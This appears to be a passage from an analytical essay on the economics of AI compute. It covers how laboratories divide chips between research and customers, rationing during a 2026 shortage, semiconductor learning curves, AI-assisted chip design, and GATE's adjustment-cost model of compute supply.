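Research gets a larger share of a laboratory's chips only if the value of using them for research rises faster than the revenue from using them to serve customers. Better AI raises both, because an AI that can replace an expensive software engineer earns more from customers and is also more useful to the laboratory's own researchers. If the two values rise equally, the division stays the same however expensive compute becomes. For research to get a larger share, AI has to improve more at AI research than at the work customers pay for, or the laboratory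 has to expect more profit from the next model.

Competition is a strong reason to expect such profits. Patel argues that laboratories serve their current models, which will look very poor within a year, mainly to convince investors to pay for better ones. A laboratory that gave up research might keep its customers only until a rival released something better. But competition can also lead laboratories to put resources into their current products. Bergen reports that when Google's Gemini overtook OpenAI's model on benchmarks in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and shifted internal resources to improving ChatGPT.

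### How laboratories have divided their compute

The best figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of documents for investors, which listed \$3 billion for training compute, \$1.8 billion for inference and \$1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost \$2 billion, and added it to training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. Research and development then cost \$5 billion, or 74 percent of the total. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, and including that spending would make the share for research smaller.

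Most of the roughly 10 percent that went to final training runs probably paid for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at \$1.50 to \$3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost \$130 million with all the low values and \$1.2 billion with all the high ones.

Two much smaller Chinese companies disclosed similar data when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's \$141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's \$216 million, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for the OLMo 3 models. These shares of spending probably understate final runs' share of computation, because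 chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Laboratories can't get many more experiments by giving up their large final training runs. If these runs use 10 percent of research compute and experiments use the rest, cancelling all of them would increase experimental compute by only 11 percent. A large increase would have to come almost entirely from compute that now serves customers or from new chips.

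At OpenAI, growth in research compute came from new chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company quadrupled its compute in 2025 and divided it about evenly between research and customers. Even with research's share falling from 74 to 50 percent, research compute would have grown about 2.7-fold. Spending on it grew less, from about \$5 billion to a projected \$9 billion, according to Epoch AI. The simple model predicts a lower share if revenue per chip-hour rose faster than the value of research. But OpenAI also had many more users to serve, so it isn't clear how much of the change was a response to higher margins.

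Laboratories can also move compute between research projects quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes one such shift in August, after the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. The number doing so on other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of these chips, and that the total in use fell by only about 2 percent. So researchers had other experiments waiting for chips. The shift was a response to a safety rule; if a higher price had caused it, some of the compute might have gone to customers instead.

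### The 100-fold rise in coding inference

OpenAI said in July that internal coding inference's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. This could mean a small or a large shift of compute from experiments to AI researchers, depending on the starting share. If the share rose from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, experiments lost almost nothing. If it rose from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, AI researchers displaced about half of everything else. From the multiple alone, we can infer only that the starting share was at most 1 percent, because the final share can't exceed 100 percent. For the same reason, a share that has grown 100-fold to reach 2 percent can't grow 100-fold again.

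Other figures from OpenAI start from a low base too. OpenAI reports that the median active user in its research department produced 56 times as many tokens with its coding agent, Codex, in June 2026 as in November 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports a 124-fold rise since December for the typical research employee. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over \$600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices. If spending rose in step with output, the December figure was about \$5 a day.

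Since then, use has kept rising fast. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher used \$2,400 a day in October and the 90th percentile \$23,000. If the top tenth of researchers each used at least \$23,000 and the next 40 percent at least \$2,400, the average was at least \$3,260 a day, or about \$1.2 billion a year for every 1,000 researchers at customer prices. At a compute margin of 70 percent, the chips would cost OpenAI about \$360 million.

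OpenAI plans to spend about \$50 billion on compute in 2026. If half goes to research, AI agents use at least 1.4 percent of research compute for every 1,000 researchers. If the average researcher used as much as one at the 90th percentile, the figure would be 10 percent. This estimate is crude, partly because the margin is a year old, but it supports Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that inference is still a small part of research spending. That share may not stay small for long, since the median researcher's use rose by 62 percent in one month.

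OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), 101 people took part. Their answers suggest that AI labour can substitute for a fair amount of experimental compute. But the question was hypothetical and compared having agents with having none, so researchers could value their agents this highly and still prefer to spend the next available chip-hour on an experiment.

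### Rationing without prices

In 2026, AI companies often limited what customers could use instead of raising prices enough to reduce demand. The Decoder suggests that raising prices was risky for companies competing for users.

Some of this rationing was deliberate. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant Copilot in April, and the coding company Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas. Anthropic changed its session limits and temporarily doubled allowances outside peak hours, which moved some work to less busy times. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, still reached their caps sooner than expected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026).

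Outages rationed compute more haphazardly. Claude's developer interface was available 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for nearly 23 hours. Established cloud companies usually achieve 99.99 percent, which would have meant 13 minutes of downtime. The founder of the software company Retool told The Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had moved to OpenAI because of the outages.

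OpenAI announced that it would shut down its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business tools. The app was to end in April and the developer interface in September. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was shelving projects for lack of compute. Sora's closure illustrates a laboratory cutting a less valuable use first, but the compute went mainly to other products, and OpenAI has not said that any went to research.

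CoreWeave demanded three-year commitments from smaller customers, which worked much like a minimum contract size. At \$2.50 an hour each, 64 H100s cost \$1.4 million for one year, but a customer who had to sign for three years committed \$4.2 million. Customers had also already booked the capacity due to open until August or September, so a new buyer in the spring had to wait or find someone willing to give up chips.

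A laboratory that raises its prices when compute is scarce collects money that can pay for more chips, while one that caps use or suffers an outage doesn't. Rationing can also make research look cheaper, because a subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing extra for another hour of compute. The laboratory can give that hour to its researchers without immediately losing revenue.

When customers pay for each token, every hour of compute that goes to research has a clear cost in lost sales. OpenAI began charging business users of Codex by the token in April. Chivers (2026) reports in *Rising AI demand sees supplies dwindle and costs rise* that Anthropic would charge some business customers for the compute they used, and that the heaviest users' bills could triple.

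### Which laboratories gain from expensive compute

High prices can slow the whole field and still give one laboratory an advantage over another. Suppose two laboratories each have \$10.5 billion a year for compute, enough for 600,000 chips at \$2 an hour. One has a long contract for 400,000 chips at that price, and the other rents all its chips at the current rate. If the rate doubles to \$4, the first laboratory pays \$7 billion for its contracted chips and can rent 100,000 more with the remaining \$3.5 billion, for a total of 500,000. The second can afford only 300,000. Both have fewer than the 600,000 they could have rented at \$2, but the first has 67 percent more than the second.

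Revenue growth can have the same effect. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic's compute spending would double between the first and second quarters of 2026, from about \$3 billion to \$6 billion. Even if Anthropic paid a third more per hour of compute, its compute would have grown by half in three months, while the world's stock grew by roughly a quarter. Part of the increase came from a rival, xAI (now part of SpaceX), which had computing power equal to about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. The data centre that xAI agreed to rent to Anthropic accounts for nearly half of that and adds about a quarter to what Anthropic had. The deal moved compute from a weaker laboratory to a stronger one without adding to the world's total.

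Owning chips protects a company from rising rents, but using them for research still means giving up the income from renting them out. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and its frontier laboratory, DeepMind, competes with services such as search and advertising for the rest.

OpenAI is trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia with a chip called Jalapeño. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as commercial systems in a benchmark, and OpenAI plans to start installing it by the end of 2026. A company that designs its own chips can avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but this doesn't increase the supply of advanced wafers and memory.

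Patel thinks expensive compute will also raise the premium that the laboratory with the most efficient model can charge. Suppose the best model finishes a task in one chip-hour and its closest rival needs two. At \$2 an hour, the rival has to charge at least \$4 to cover its compute, so the better laboratory can charge nearly \$4 and earn almost \$2 per task. At \$20 an hour, it can charge nearly \$40 and earn almost \$20, but it still earns only about one dollar for each dollar it spends on compute. If it had an old contract at \$2 an hour, it would earn almost \$38 on the same task. The premium therefore helps a laboratory most when its efficient model runs on cheap chips. Customers would buy fewer tasks at the higher price, however.

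Patel concludes that a newcomer without revenue would struggle to compete for compute if it cost 15 times as much as it does now. Even at today's prices, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed for a leading model, and argues that three of them have had little success for their money. So money and chips aren't enough to keep a laboratory at the frontier.

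When experiments are expensive, followers have the advantage of being able to copy what the leaders have already tested. For every dollar of final training in 2024, OpenAI spent about \$9 on other research compute, while MiniMax spent about \$3. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Denain and Wu consider the difference in spending suggestive but weak evidence of copying, since Z.ai's ratio is close to OpenAI's and MiniMax's ratio would be too without its video models.

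The effect of this concentration on overall AI progress depends partly on how much the laboratories duplicate each other's work. If two equal laboratories secretly run the same experiments, giving all their chips to one of them could double useful research without any new compute. If they explore different ideas, the transfer adds nothing, and the field may lose good ideas that only the other laboratory would have tried. Laboratories probably duplicate some work because much of their research is secret, but nobody has measured how much.

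Leading laboratories can keep gaining share of the world's compute for a few more years. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together have 20 percent of it expand a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. They have less room to grow if their largest competitors expand as fast. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and xAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the operational total at the end of 2025. If the five grew a third faster than the total, they would use all of it in a little over three years. After that, one of them could expand faster than the world's supply only by taking compute from the others.

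## Learning curves and AI-assisted chip research

A boom raises the price of compute at first but may lower it later. Chipmakers usually waste less as they gain experience, and high profits can pay for research on better chips. If these effects are strong, rising prices weaken the investment loop less than one would predict from the supply curve alone.

### The learning curve

A learning curve links the cost of a unit to cumulative output $X$, which is everything the industry has produced so far:

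$$\text{unit cost} = c\,X^{-b}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the first unit and $b$ measures how quickly costs fall with experience. Every doubling of $X$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. If costs fall by 20 percent per doubling, then $2^{-b} = 0.8$ and $b$ is about 0.32. Each 20 percent reduction takes twice as much additional output as the last. An industry that has made a million chips has to make another million for the next reduction and two million more for the one after that.

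Much of the learning in chipmaking consists of raising the yield, the share of chips that work. According to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), as much as 90 percent of a new chip's output can be faulty at first, and the failure rate can fall below 10 percent with experience. If the yield rises from 10 to 90 percent, the cost of a working chip falls to a ninth. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, this takes about ten doublings. After that, better yields can't save much more, and further savings have to come from cheaper processing or a new generation of chips.

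### Adding learning to the damping factor

The calculation below extends the earlier supply curve and does not come from any of the studies cited here. Without learning, 1 percent more spending buys the industry $\varphi = \eta/(1+\eta)$ percent more compute, where $\eta$ is the price elasticity of supply. With learning, the supply price becomes

$$P = X^{-b}\left(\frac{Q}{k}\right)^{1/\eta}.$$

Suppose buyers had spent 1 percent more in every year so far. Annual output $Q$ and cumulative output $X$ would then both be higher by the same percentage, $q$. Rising marginal cost would raise the price by $q/\eta$ percent, and learning would lower it by $bq$ percent. Spending is price times quantity, so

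$$1 = q + \frac{q}{\eta} - bq.$$

Because $1 + 1/\eta$ equals $1/\varphi$, the new damping factor is

$$\varphi_{\text{learning}} = \frac{\varphi}{1 - b\varphi}.$$

Learning exactly offsets rising marginal cost when this factor is 1, which happens when $\eta b = 1$. With $b$ at 0.32, this requires a supply elasticity $\eta$ of about 3.1. If supply is more elastic than that, extra demand makes compute cheaper in the long run.

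| Supply elasticity $\eta$ | $\varphi$ without learning | $\varphi$ with learning | Compute from tenfold spending, without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 3.1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 6.3 times | 12 times |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.47 | 10 times | 30 times |

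Learning helps least when chip supply hardly responds to higher prices, which is also when the investment loop most needs it. A boom then produces few extra chips, so chipmakers gain little extra experience.

The formula also assumes that buyers have always spent more and that experience lowers costs immediately. The first assumption fails in the first year of a boom. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up about 60 percent of cumulative output. If a boom adds 10 percent to that year's output, cumulative output rises by only 6 percent and learning cuts costs by about 2 percent, while rising marginal cost adds about 10 percent to the price if the supply elasticity is 1. If chipmakers need a year to turn experience into savings, learning has no effect in the first year and the original $\varphi$ applies.

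The formula treats both chips and experience as permanent, but both can depreciate. Chips eventually wear out, so a one-year boom increases the stock of compute only temporarily. Experience can lose its value when factories move to a new production process, so a surge in demand for one generation of chips might do little to lower the cost of the next.

Competitive pricing is perhaps the weakest assumption. The formula requires prices to fall as much as costs do. If chip designers or foundries keep the savings as profit, $\varphi$ does not change unless they spend the profit on new capacity.

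### Evidence from memory chips

For decades, the usual estimate was that semiconductor costs fell by 28 percent each time total output doubled. Irwin and Klenow traced this number through a government report to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 study by the US Department of Commerce. The department had simply compared average prices of integrated circuits with total output between 1964 and 1975.

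Irwin and Klenow used much better data. They had quarterly prices and shipments from 32 firms for seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from a model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In this model, a firm with a larger market share earns a larger margin. With their assumed demand elasticity of 1.8, a firm with 18 percent of the market has a marginal cost 10 percent below the price. This cost is net of the future savings the firm expects from the experience it gains today.

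They then estimated how this cost changed with experience, which they defined as

$$\text{experience} = \text{own output} + s_1 \times \text{output of other domestic firms} + s_2 \times \text{output of foreign firms},$$

with all outputs cumulative. The estimated learning rates ranged from 10 to 27 percent per doubling across the generations and averaged 20 percent. A second version of the model gave more precise estimates of the spillovers, with averages of 0.28 for $s_1$ and 0.32 for $s_2$. So a firm learned about three times as much from one of its own chips as from a competitor's, and it made little difference whether the competitor was in the same country. But competitors together usually produced more than three times as much as any one firm, so in total they contributed more to its experience than its own production did.

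Learning carried over from one generation to the next in only two of the seven cases, and only weakly in those. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later paper on DRAM, also supports caution about the 20 percent figure. It finds smaller learning effects once the model accounts for firms that make several kinds of chip, and stronger learning early in a chip's life.

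These results are old, but they concern DRAM, which AI chips depend on. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips, though stacking is a newer and harder step, and its learning rate could be quite different.

### Evidence from foundries

The best recent estimates for logic chips come from *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they paid foundries for wafers. The sample covers about a fifth of the wafers ordered worldwide by companies without their own factories, and it excludes memory chips.

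The estimated learning rate depends on whose experience is counted. The paper does not include the table's last column, which applies the condition $\eta b = 1$ to each estimate.

| Experience that lowers a foundry's cost | Cost reduction per doubling | 95 percent interval | $b$ | Supply elasticity at which learning offsets rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own output with the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% | 0.07 | 15 |
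| Also its output with other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Also foreign output with the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% | 0.36 | 2.7 |

The prices of 90-nanometre wafers show why the estimates differ so much. Prices in Taiwan and Japan started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which fell slowly. If foundries learn only from their own production, China seems to have learned very little. But if they also learn from foreign foundries, China could start cheaply because others had already solved many of the problems.

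Goldberg and colleagues prefer the 22 percent estimate, which is also closest to what people in the industry believe. But they acknowledge that the foreign spillovers may include better machines from suppliers such as ASML. Those machines might have improved even without more chip production. They also can't rule out that China and other followers subsidised their early production, which would look like learning in these data. The 22 percent estimate is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the effect of a demand surge.

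The data include only each foundry's country, so the model treats each country as one firm. In the model, a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of foreign output, compared with about three times in the DRAM study. But foreign output is often more than seven times as large as a foundry's own, so spillovers still matter a great deal. These spillovers depend on foundries continuing to share designers and equipment suppliers, which export restrictions could prevent.

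Little other work exists on the question. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a presentation from the same project, claims that there has been no rigorous evidence since Irwin and Klenow. This is slightly too strong given the later DRAM paper, but it is fair for logic chips. Neither dataset covers AI chips.

These rates are also difficult to apply to AI. When AI companies outbid phone makers for wafers, the total number of wafers stays the same, so the foundry gains almost no extra experience with its process. Even if total production grew, some costs would fall much more than others. In 2025, AI chips used about 12 percent of advanced logic production but over 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. If AI chip production had always been twice as large and other production had stayed the same, a 20 percent learning rate would make logic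 less than 4 percent cheaper and HBM about 19 percent cheaper. Learning from the AI boom should therefore mainly reduce the cost of memory and packaging.

### Experience or the passage of time

A learning curve can fit the data very well even if experience does nothing. The main rival explanation is Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. In its general form, it says that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, however much the industry produces. If cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate $g$, then

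$$X^{-b} = \left(X_0 e^{gt}\right)^{-b} = X_0^{-b}\,e^{-bgt}.$$

The right-hand side is a constant annual decline, as in Moore's law. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Moore's law with Wright's law, the learning curve, on data for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two were nearly tied because output had grown roughly exponentially in most of the industries.

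AI chips have the same problem. Epoch AI's figures suggest that their performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year between Nvidia's H100 and B200, while sales of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If experience caused the whole improvement, then

$$b = \frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.29,$$

which means that costs fell by 18 percent per doubling. This looks like a striking confirmation of Irwin and Klenow's 20 percent. But the same numbers fit a world in which chips get 1.3 times better every year regardless of demand. If output had always been twice as large, compute would be 18 percent cheaper in the first world and no cheaper in the second.

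The estimate also depends on the unit of output. Computing capacity grows partly because each chip gets better, so using it to measure experience includes some of the progress that experience is supposed to explain. Factories learn from processing wafers. If new fabs increase wafer output about 1.2-fold a year, as Patel estimates, the same improvement would require $b$ to be about 1.4, with costs falling by 63 percent per doubling. Nobody has found learning that fast in semiconductors, so much of the improvement must have come from other sources, such as better designs or lower margins.

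Studies of individual firms help a little, because firms gain experience at different speeds. Irwin and Klenow report that their simpler regressions of price on world output give similar results when they control for time, but they also cite a 1992 study by Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after controlling for time and current output. Their own method infers low costs from high market shares. Firms with high market shares also tend to accumulate more output, so part of the relation between cumulative output and cost may come from the model's assumptions.

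*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that chipmakers learn through deliberate work to improve yields and reduce costs, not simply by producing more. It also finds that some knowledge is lost when a company transfers a new process away from the site that developed it. TSMC is building about 20 fabs at once, and if its best engineers are busy starting up new fabs, they have less time to improve yields in the old ones. A very rapid expansion could therefore produce less learning per wafer than a slow one.

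A demand surge probably lowers later production costs, but by less than the 20 percent learning curve predicts. If only half of the measured relation is causal, $b$ is 0.16 and the elasticity of supply must exceed 6 for learning to offset rising marginal cost.

### Who keeps the savings

Falling chip production costs help AI research only if sellers pass the savings on. Suppose a chip costs \$8,000 to make and sells for \$40,000, and learning cuts the production cost by 20 percent, to \$6,400. If the chip's designer keeps the same percentage margin, the price also falls by 20 percent, to \$32,000. If the designer passes on only the \$1,600 it saved, the price falls by 4 percent. In a shortage, it may not cut the price at all.

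With the 4 percent price cut, the effective $b$ is only 0.06, and learning offsets rising marginal cost only at a supply elasticity of about 17. Price can also fall by more than cost. If competition forced the designer to sell the chip for \$16,000, twice its original cost, the price would fall by 60 percent without any learning. This could happen only once, but it would lower the price about as much as four doublings of output at 20 percent each.

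A foundry has a reason to charge less early on if it expects the experience from extra orders to lower its later costs. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's wafer prices would have been about 9 percent higher, and its profit margins nearly 9 percentage points higher, if its foundries had ignored this benefit. The incentive largely disappears when the factories are full, because a lower price can't increase production. TSMC therefore has less reason to lower prices to gain experience in 2026 than it had for most of the period Goldberg and colleagues studied.

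During the 2026 shortage, H100 rents rose by about 50 percent between January and August, far more than the cost of making the chip. Performance per dollar therefore fell for laboratories that rent their compute, even though chip designers kept improving their products.

### Where better price-performance comes from

For much of the industry's history, chips got cheaper mainly because each new generation fitted more transistors onto the same area at little extra cost. That source of progress has weakened. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) reports that the cost per transistor followed Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to 2012 but has since been higher than predicted. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the consultancy Creative Strategies estimates that this cost was roughly flat for several generations and is now rising with TSMC's newest processes, N2 and A16. This is one firm's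 estimate, but it fits the longer trend.

Existing processes can still get cheaper. TechInsights' *Most Wafer Production Costs Fell in 2024* found lower costs for most of the wafers in its model and forecast another fall in 2025. The analysis leaves out packaging, a significant part of making an AI chip. Together with the transistor estimates, it suggests that each new process starts out more expensive than the last but gets cheaper with experience. Buyers gain only after these savings offset the higher starting cost.

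Cheap transistors therefore do not explain the 1.3-fold annual improvement in AI chips, and computing power per wafer grew too slowly to explain it either. The B200 has roughly twice the logic silicon of the H100, but the price-performance figures imply that it costs only about 1.4 times as much. So a large part of the improvement came from a lower price per unit of silicon, which may reflect cheaper production or Nvidia accepting less profit per unit. This lower price is a less reliable basis for extrapolation than a steady technical trend.

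### The returns to chip research

Research can improve chips even if production doesn't increase. If AI speeds up this research, the technical progress that raises $k$ in the earlier supply curve becomes part of the feedback loop.

If each chip provides $a$ units of compute, a budget that buys $N$ chips buys $aN$ units. A design that raises $a$ by 10 percent, while using the same wafers and memory, provides 10 percent more compute for the same money. The damping factor reduces the gain from a larger budget but not this gain, because a better design does not require anyone to buy more chips. AI-assisted chip design could therefore strengthen the loop even when fabs are at full capacity.

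Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this work for their point that new ideas in semiconductors get harder to find.

Yet 18-fold growth over about four decades is only 7 percent a year, while doubling transistor density every two years is about 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms. The return to research, measured as before, was thus about 5, compared with about 1 for AI software in the earlier calibration.

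If AI doubled effective chip research, and discovery rose in proportion to effort, density would at first grow twice as fast. With a return of 5, the growth rate would fall back to its original level only after a 32-fold improvement, about seven years later. After two years, density would be 3.4 times its starting level, compared with 1.9 times without AI. These figures are probably too optimistic, because they apply the historical relation to a future in which transistors may be approaching physical limits.

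They also depend on measuring progress by density. Since 2012 the cost per transistor has fallen slowly while chipmakers have kept spending heavily on research, so a return calculated from cost would be far lower than 5. For AI, the relevant measure is useful compute per dollar, which designers can also improve through better memory systems or arithmetic that uses fewer bits. Research on these may still have high returns, but some gains, such as those from using fewer bits, can't continue indefinitely.

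### What AI already does in chip design

By 2026, several companies had described using AI in chip design. Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place a chip's large blocks, and Google has used the resulting layouts in several generations of its TPU chips. Other researchers dispute how much better these layouts are than those of conventional design software. Nvidia's *ChipNeMo* (2023) adapted language models to answer engineers' questions, write scripts for design tools and summarise bug reports.

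In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies numbers. Google's designers had to verify the change before including it in a forthcoming TPU. An AI system thus improved the kind of hardware that trains its successors, though only through a small change to one circuit.

These examples show that AI contributes to chip design, but not that it makes chips improve faster. Design software has automated parts of the work for decades, yet improving chips has still required increasing research effort. Convincing evidence would be that similar design projects take less time with current AI than without it, or that price-performance has improved faster than its earlier trend. The recent improvement of 1.3-fold a year does not suggest such an acceleration, though chips designed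 with the strongest 2026 models would not be on sale yet.

AI might also speed up learning in the factory. If yields improve because engineers deliberately look for the causes of defects, AI could analyse more measurements and suggest more fixes for each wafer. This would raise the learning rate itself, so chipmakers would get larger savings from the same production. They would still have to test the fixes on real wafers, and faster analysis wouldn't shorten those tests.

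### From a better design to working compute

An improved algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as a company installs it, but a better chip must first be manufactured. Production and installation take about seven months, as they do for wafers diverted from phones.

AI can shorten the design stage more easily than the other stages. If design takes 24 months and the other stages take seven, a fourfold speed-up in design cuts the total from 31 months to 13. Even if design took no time, the other stages would delay new chips by seven months, enough time for two successive training runs. Testing the first chips and correcting mistakes would take longer still.

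The new chips then have to replace or outnumber the old ones. Suppose a new design doubles the compute from each wafer and every factory switches to it at once. If the world's stock of compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in the following year, it grows fourfold instead. That is a gain of 60 percent after one year, rising to 84 percent after two. A software improvement that doubled the efficiency of every existing chip would provide its full benefit immediately.

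## How takeoff models represent the supply of compute

Forecasts of takeoff depend on what happens to compute when AI suddenly becomes more useful. Some modellers hold the stock of compute fixed, and others let it grow along a preset path. In both cases, better AI doesn't lead anyone in the model to order more chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes this response and makes rapid expansion expensive, so it is the closest of these models to a market, although it contains no prices.

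### How GATE chooses investment

GATE simulates the world economy from the start of 2025. An imaginary "social planner" controls the economy and divides its output among consumption, compute, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner chooses the division that maximizes the total value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

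Extra compute can go to training, which increases the share of work tasks that AI can do, or to running AI, which adds "digital workers" to tasks AI can already do. Both raise output, and the planner invests part of the increase in more compute, so the investment loop runs across the whole economy.

If AI becomes more useful, the planner consumes less and buys more compute until the last dollar spent on it is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. In the standard version, the planner knows from the beginning how much compute it takes to automate each task, so investment rises before the benefits arrive. In a more realistic optional version, the planner starts out thinking that automation might stall at some level, then invests more as compute grows and it learns that automation hasn't stalled.

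GATE leaves out almost all of the software loop. Software progress in the model depends on spending on software research, and AI researchers have no separate role. The model divides compute between training and running AI, with none set aside for experiments. With the default inputs, doubling spending on software research makes software improve only 10 percent faster at first. Users can raise this figure to represent automated research, but better AI would still speed up research only by making more money available for it.

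### The cost of growing quickly

Adjustment costs are the extra cost of expanding quickly rather than slowly. Let $V$ be the value of the existing stock of compute at the price a small buyer would pay for it today, and $N$ the value of the compute added in a year at the same price. GATE's equation for the spending $S$ that this requires can then be written as

$$S = \frac{V}{\chi a}\left[\left(1+\frac{aN}{V}\right)^{\chi}-1\right].$$

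The exponent $\chi$ determines how steeply costs rise with the speed of expansion, and $a$ is a timescale in years. When $N$ is tiny compared with $V$, $S$ is about equal to $N$ and the buyer pays the ordinary price. As $N$ grows relative to $V$, each additional unit costs more.

Epoch AI sets the exponent at 4 and considers values from 3 to 5. It uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and argues that the one for compute should be much higher, because AI chips depend on lithography machines, packaging and specialised chemicals that are hard to scale up. The choice of 4 is a judgement rather than an estimate from data. The two-year timescale is better supported, as it comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Epoch AI considers timescales from one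 to four years.

Suppose the existing stock is worth \$100 billion and the world adds \$50 billion of compute a year. With the default values, this costs

$$S = \frac{100}{8}\left[(1+1)^4-1\right] \approx 188$$

billion dollars. If spending doubles at once to \$375 billion, the amount of new compute rises only from \$50 billion to \$68 billion. To double the new compute at once, spending would have to rise to \$1,000 billion, more than five times as much as before.

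The same expansion costs far less when it is spread over several years. GATE assumes that 30 percent of the compute stock wears out each year, so adding 50 percent each year leaves net growth of 20 percent, and the stock doubles in about three and a half years. If spending also doubles gradually over that time, the world ends up adding \$100 billion of compute a year, twice the original amount. The additions grow in proportion to spending because new compute is still 50 percent of the stock.

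The next table shows how the inputs affect what money buys. The figures follow from the equation and are not results of GATE simulations.

| Exponent $\chi$ | Timescale $a$ | New compute if spending equals the stock's value | New compute if spending is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 59% of the stock | 214% of the stock |
| 3 | 2 years | 46% | 147% |
| 4 | 1 year | 50% | 153% |
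| 4 (default) | 2 years (default) | 37% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 years | 26% | 64% |
| 5 | 2 years | 31% | 76% |
| 5 | 4 years | 21% | 47% |

With the default values, spending the stock's entire value in a year adds barely more than the 30 percent of the stock that wears out. With the harshest values, the stock shrinks despite the same spending.

Epoch AI seems to make an error in its example of these costs. It says that with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, a planner who invests an amount equal to the value of the stock in one year loses around 70 percent of the money to adjustment costs. The equation gives a loss of 27 percent, so 70 percent is roughly the share the planner keeps.

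Treating spending per unit of new compute as the price makes these costs comparable with the supply curve used earlier. When new compute equals half the existing stock, 1 percent more spending buys 0.47 percent more compute. This falls to 0.37 percent when new compute equals the whole stock, and approaches one third of a percent in a very fast expansion. The 0.37 figure implies a price elasticity of supply of about 0.6. GATE therefore weakens the investment loop most when the planner most urgently wants compute.

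The equation still overstates how quickly the supply of compute can grow. It lets the planner get more compute immediately by paying more, whereas the 2026 market offered almost no extra compute within weeks at any price. A model with construction delays would hold supply nearly fixed at first and let it jump later. This difference matters little to a forecast of the economy in 2040, but it could matter a great deal for a software feedback loop in which each cycle takes months.

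GATE's equation is too pessimistic in another respect. Its adjustment costs use up real output, as if the extra money had gone into overtime and wasted materials. In a market, much of a high price is profit for suppliers, who can use it to add capacity.

### GATE's starting values and what happened next

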